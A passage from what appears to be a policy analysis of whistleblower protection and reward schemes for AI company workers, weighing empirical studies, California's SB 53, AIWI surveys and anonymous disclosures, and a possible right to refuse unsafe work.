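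Half of the 30 first reported the problem internally, and half went straight to someone outside. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. The table gives other findings. Where it shows a range, the lower figure includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure adds all those the sources left uncertain.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost a job unjustly | 20–30% |
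| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |

Whistleblowers have reason to describe their motives as moral, so Beri and Baker compared their accounts with other people's. They also cite a study of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers who stood to receive a share of the money the government recovered, and who also named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence of how people respond to an offer of money, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

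The main limitation is that everyone in the sample spoke up. At least 43% feared retaliation but spoke up anyway. If ten engineers know about a failed safety test and only one reports it, a study like this can include only her, so it cannot show what would have persuaded the other nine. To reduce this problem, Beri and Baker collected information about colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too patchy to publish.

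Famous cases may also involve more retaliation than ordinary ones, since a dismissal can make a case famous. The sample does not closely resemble the staff of an AI company, because 43% of the cases concerned governments, with the National Security Agency appearing three times. Beri and Baker conclude that protection could make people significantly more likely to report. That is plausible, but they did not compare workers who had legal protection with workers who lacked it.

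### Does protection produce more reports?

A better test compares similar workers who would lose different amounts if their employers dismissed them. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) does this by using increases in unemployment benefits that US states made at different times. After a state raised its benefits, employees there sent OSHA more workplace safety complaints. This suggests that fear of losing income keeps some workers from reporting.

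It does not show that a retaliation statute would work as well. Unemployment benefits usually arrive within weeks, whereas Trevor Murray spent years suing UBS and ended up with no award. An AI engineer could also lose much more than unemployment benefits would replace, especially if most of her wealth is in unvested equity.

The evidence on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is less encouraging. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the employees' share did not rise after Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002. The study covered only about two years under the new law, and many frauds take longer than that to come to light, so it may have missed a later effect.

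The evidence that reports change what companies do is better. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) found that companies whose employees had complained to OSHA under Sarbanes-Oxley misreported their finances less afterwards, compared with similar companies. Employees seldom win these cases at OSHA, but their complaints may still help the public.

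Protection can also attract false reports. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), participants made more false accusations when the rules protected anyone who claimed to believe their accusation. Most statutes for AI workers are harder to abuse because they also require the belief to be reasonable.

### Do rewards produce more reports?

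The False Claims Act, the federal fraud statute, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. The government pays for much of American health care, so an employee who exposes a fraud there has a good chance of a reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The size of this gap suggests that rewards may lead more employees to report, although health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards, and the study included few health care frauds.

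The Securities and Exchange Commission's programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips, if those penalties exceed $1 million. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at companies that weren't already exposed to similar rewards under state law. They used companies that were already exposed as a comparison group, because the federal programme changed less for them.

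This is good evidence that the programme deterred fraud. But the Dodd-Frank Act introduced the rewards together with new protection from retaliation, so the result does not show how much either would achieve alone. The result also measures fraud rather than reports. A successful programme could even receive fewer good tips over time, because staff would have less to report.

Experiments can test the effect of money separately from the effect of protection. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens their moral reasons for reporting. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found little sign of that weakening in their laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers*. But Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 American employees for *The Incentives Matrix*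 and concluded that a reward can be unnecessary or even counterproductive when employees already find the misconduct morally offensive.

That caution could apply to AI safety staff, many of whom chose their jobs because they worry about the technology. A small payment might make a warning look self-interested without covering what the worker stands to lose. But people in experiments and surveys do not risk their careers, so their answers may understate how much money matters to someone who does.

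### Weak tips and late tips

Rewards may tempt people to send poor tips in the hope of payment. According to Beri and Baker, the Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people. These figures do not give a success rate, because an award often follows a tip from several years earlier. The total also overstates how many people the programme attracts, since two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips.

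Weak tips still take time to read. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the Commission has only 30 to 50 employees to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year. But they argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many succeed, because a company would gain less by obeying the law if regulators often punished innocent companies. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that weak cases were more common in health care, where rewards were available.

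Officials may not be able to tell a good technical warning about AI from a bad one. A financial regulator can check a tip against bank records, but an official who is told that a model can help design a pathogen may need to test the model and may need a biologist to interpret the result. A reward programme without that expertise could lose an engineer's report among speculative tips from people who have never seen the model.

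Rewards can also encourage delay, because a larger violation may bring a larger payment. Penalties under SB 53 depend on how severe the violation is, so a worker who received a share could gain by waiting until a minor breach became a serious one. Existing programmes discourage waiting. Under the False Claims Act, the first person to sue normally excludes later ones, and the Commission can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. The Commission also lets a whistleblower report inside the company first, and treats the date of that report as her filing date if she contacts the Commission within 120 days.

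### Would a reward work for AI safety?

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty. They suggest a higher share than the Commission's 10% to 30%, unless penalties are so large that this range would compensate people for leaving lucrative careers. They draw on Givati's economic work, which finds that the best reward rises with the company's gain from breaking the law and with the whistleblower's personal cost. The reward must stay below the penalty, or the company and the whistleblower could arrange a violation and share the amount left after paying the penalty.

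SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and its penalties are too small to fund a large one. A reward of 10% to 30% of the $1 million maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000. Even $300,000 is less than seven months' pay for a typical Anthropic engineer, based on the figures Gitau and colleagues cite.

An award set as a percentage of the penalty also pays nothing to a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there is no penalty. Congress could instead pay a fixed amount from a public fund when an agency confirms a serious danger, whether or not the company broke a rule. That would let an agency reward an early warning before anyone had been hurt. But someone would have to decide which warnings deserved payment, and it is harder to verify that a disaster was prevented than that a fraud took place.

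On balance, there is a good case for rewarding workers who report an AI company that has broken a clear rule and faces a large penalty. For dangers that break no law, Congress would probably do better to start by protecting workers who report and quickly replacing any pay they lose, since nobody has tested rewards for forecasts of harm.

### Do AI workers know and trust their channels?

A reward or a legal right can influence people only if they know about it and expect someone to act. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of employees at frontier AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded AIWI, and the paper does not include the number of respondents. A unanimous result from ten people would mean much less than one from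 several hundred.

AIWI has also published anonymous comments from its survey. One employee found it uncomfortable even to ask about the company's whistleblowing procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences", not dismissal, from using official channels. Such retaliation is hard to prove, so a stronger ban on it might not reassure this employee much.

AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how their companies assess concerns. AIWI says respondents don't have to name their employer, and that the survey includes industry-specific questions to help detect outsiders. As of June 2026, AIWI had published the design but no results. Even with many replies, the results may not be representative, because people who volunteer may be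 more worried about their employers or more willing to talk than their colleagues.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on the university's interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. Many could describe safeguards they wanted but lacked the authority or support to introduce. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said interviewees worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". The announcement does not give the number of interviews, and the study was not limited to companies that build frontier models. Still, the findings suggest that teaching engineers to recognise problems will achieve little if their employers reward only speed.

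Companies describe their own channels more favourably. AIWI cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. Of the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their channels had uncovered more than 80% of the damage. Companies can count only the misconduct they eventually discover, so the survey probably overstates how much their channels catch.

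### Where AI insiders have gone

AIWI reviewed more than 70 AI and technology cases and published 22 of them. Six involve people who gave their names, and all six tried internal channels before external ones. The other 16 are anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, and all reached the public through journalists.

AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces disclosure by named people. Its cases are a weak basis for that claim, because it chose them from public sources and the named cases unfolded over a much longer period. Neither group would normally include an employee who quietly persuaded her manager to fix a problem or sent a confidential report to a regulator. The 16 disclosures do show that some people will speak without clear legal protection if they think they can stay anonymous.

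However, anonymity can fail. In one AIWI case, OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, documents and emails to help trace leaks. Winning in court may not restore a worker's career either. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but was still unemployed when AIWI described his case.

### SB 53's first year

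SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but there is almost no public evidence of how workers have used it, partly because covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI will not show whether SB 53's whistleblower sections work, because xAI fired Kim in September 2025 (BAM Law, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*), before the law took effect.

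Most news coverage of the law has been about what legislators removed from it. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, earlier drafts protected all employees, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments in early September 2025 limited the new protection to covered employees. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, later said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

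Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to the newspaper. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies needed to protect their trade secrets. Nobody has shown that broader coverage would have this effect at AI companies. The law does allow a covered employee to report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, so the newspaper overstates the law's weakness when it claims in a table that the law protects nobody before harm occurs.

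California was slow to set up its official system for reporting incidents. In February 2026, Mondaq reported that the Office of Emergency Services had not released it and was offering contact details in the meantime. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since been building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law* (2026). Ganz and Koch hope SB 53 will force the state to acquire the technical knowledge that insiders now think it lacks.

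The first official figures should come in 2027. Section 22757.14(d) of the California Legislature's *SB 53* requires the Attorney General to send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. The act does not expressly require publication, although reports to the legislature normally become public. It also sets no firm deadline. The Attorney General's duty begins on 1 January 2027, whereas the same section requires another department to report "on or before" that date.

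The figures will cover only reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. They will omit reports that stay inside a company or go only to a federal agency, and they need not include breaches that other employees report under section 1102.5. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. There are so few frontier developers that even stating the type of danger might identify someone, so the first report may contain little more than a total.

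The total number of reports to the Attorney General would be hard to interpret. If there were none, the companies might be handling problems well, or their employees might be afraid or unaware of their rights. The legislature could learn more by also requiring companies to publish the figures AIWI has asked for on internal reports.

New York may provide a useful comparison with California. In September 2026 its Attorney General, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential online portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. If both states published figures on the reports they receive, researchers could begin to see whether New York's broader protection leads to more useful reports or mostly weak ones. They would have to account for the publicity around James's appeal and California's larger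 number of AI developers.

### Do workers use the right to refuse?

There is even less evidence on refusals. OSHA's published statistics group complaints by statute, so they do not separate a truck driver punished for refusing to drive from one punished for reporting bad brakes. They also leave out refusals that succeed, because a driver has no reason to complain to OSHA if the dispatcher accepts that the truck is unsafe and sends another.

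Court cases have the opposite bias, because they involve refusals that ended in a serious dispute. Alphonse Maddin's case shows that a driver may leave a trailer behind when he fears freezing to death, and Garrahan's finding that OSHA staff had wrongly dismissed some complaints suggests that workers with good reasons to refuse can lose. Neither shows how often workers make safety complaints for bad reasons, such as to avoid an unpleasant job.

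In 1982 Congress protected truck drivers who refuse unsafe work, and it later added refusal clauses to the nuclear and consumer product laws. It would have been less likely to add them if the trucking clause had caused obvious chaos. But a driver's refusal usually delays one load, while an engineer's could delay a product with millions of users, so the incentive to misuse the right may be stronger at an AI company. If Congress adds a refusal clause to the AWPA, it should require the Labor Department to count refusals separately and record whether someone later confirmed the danger.
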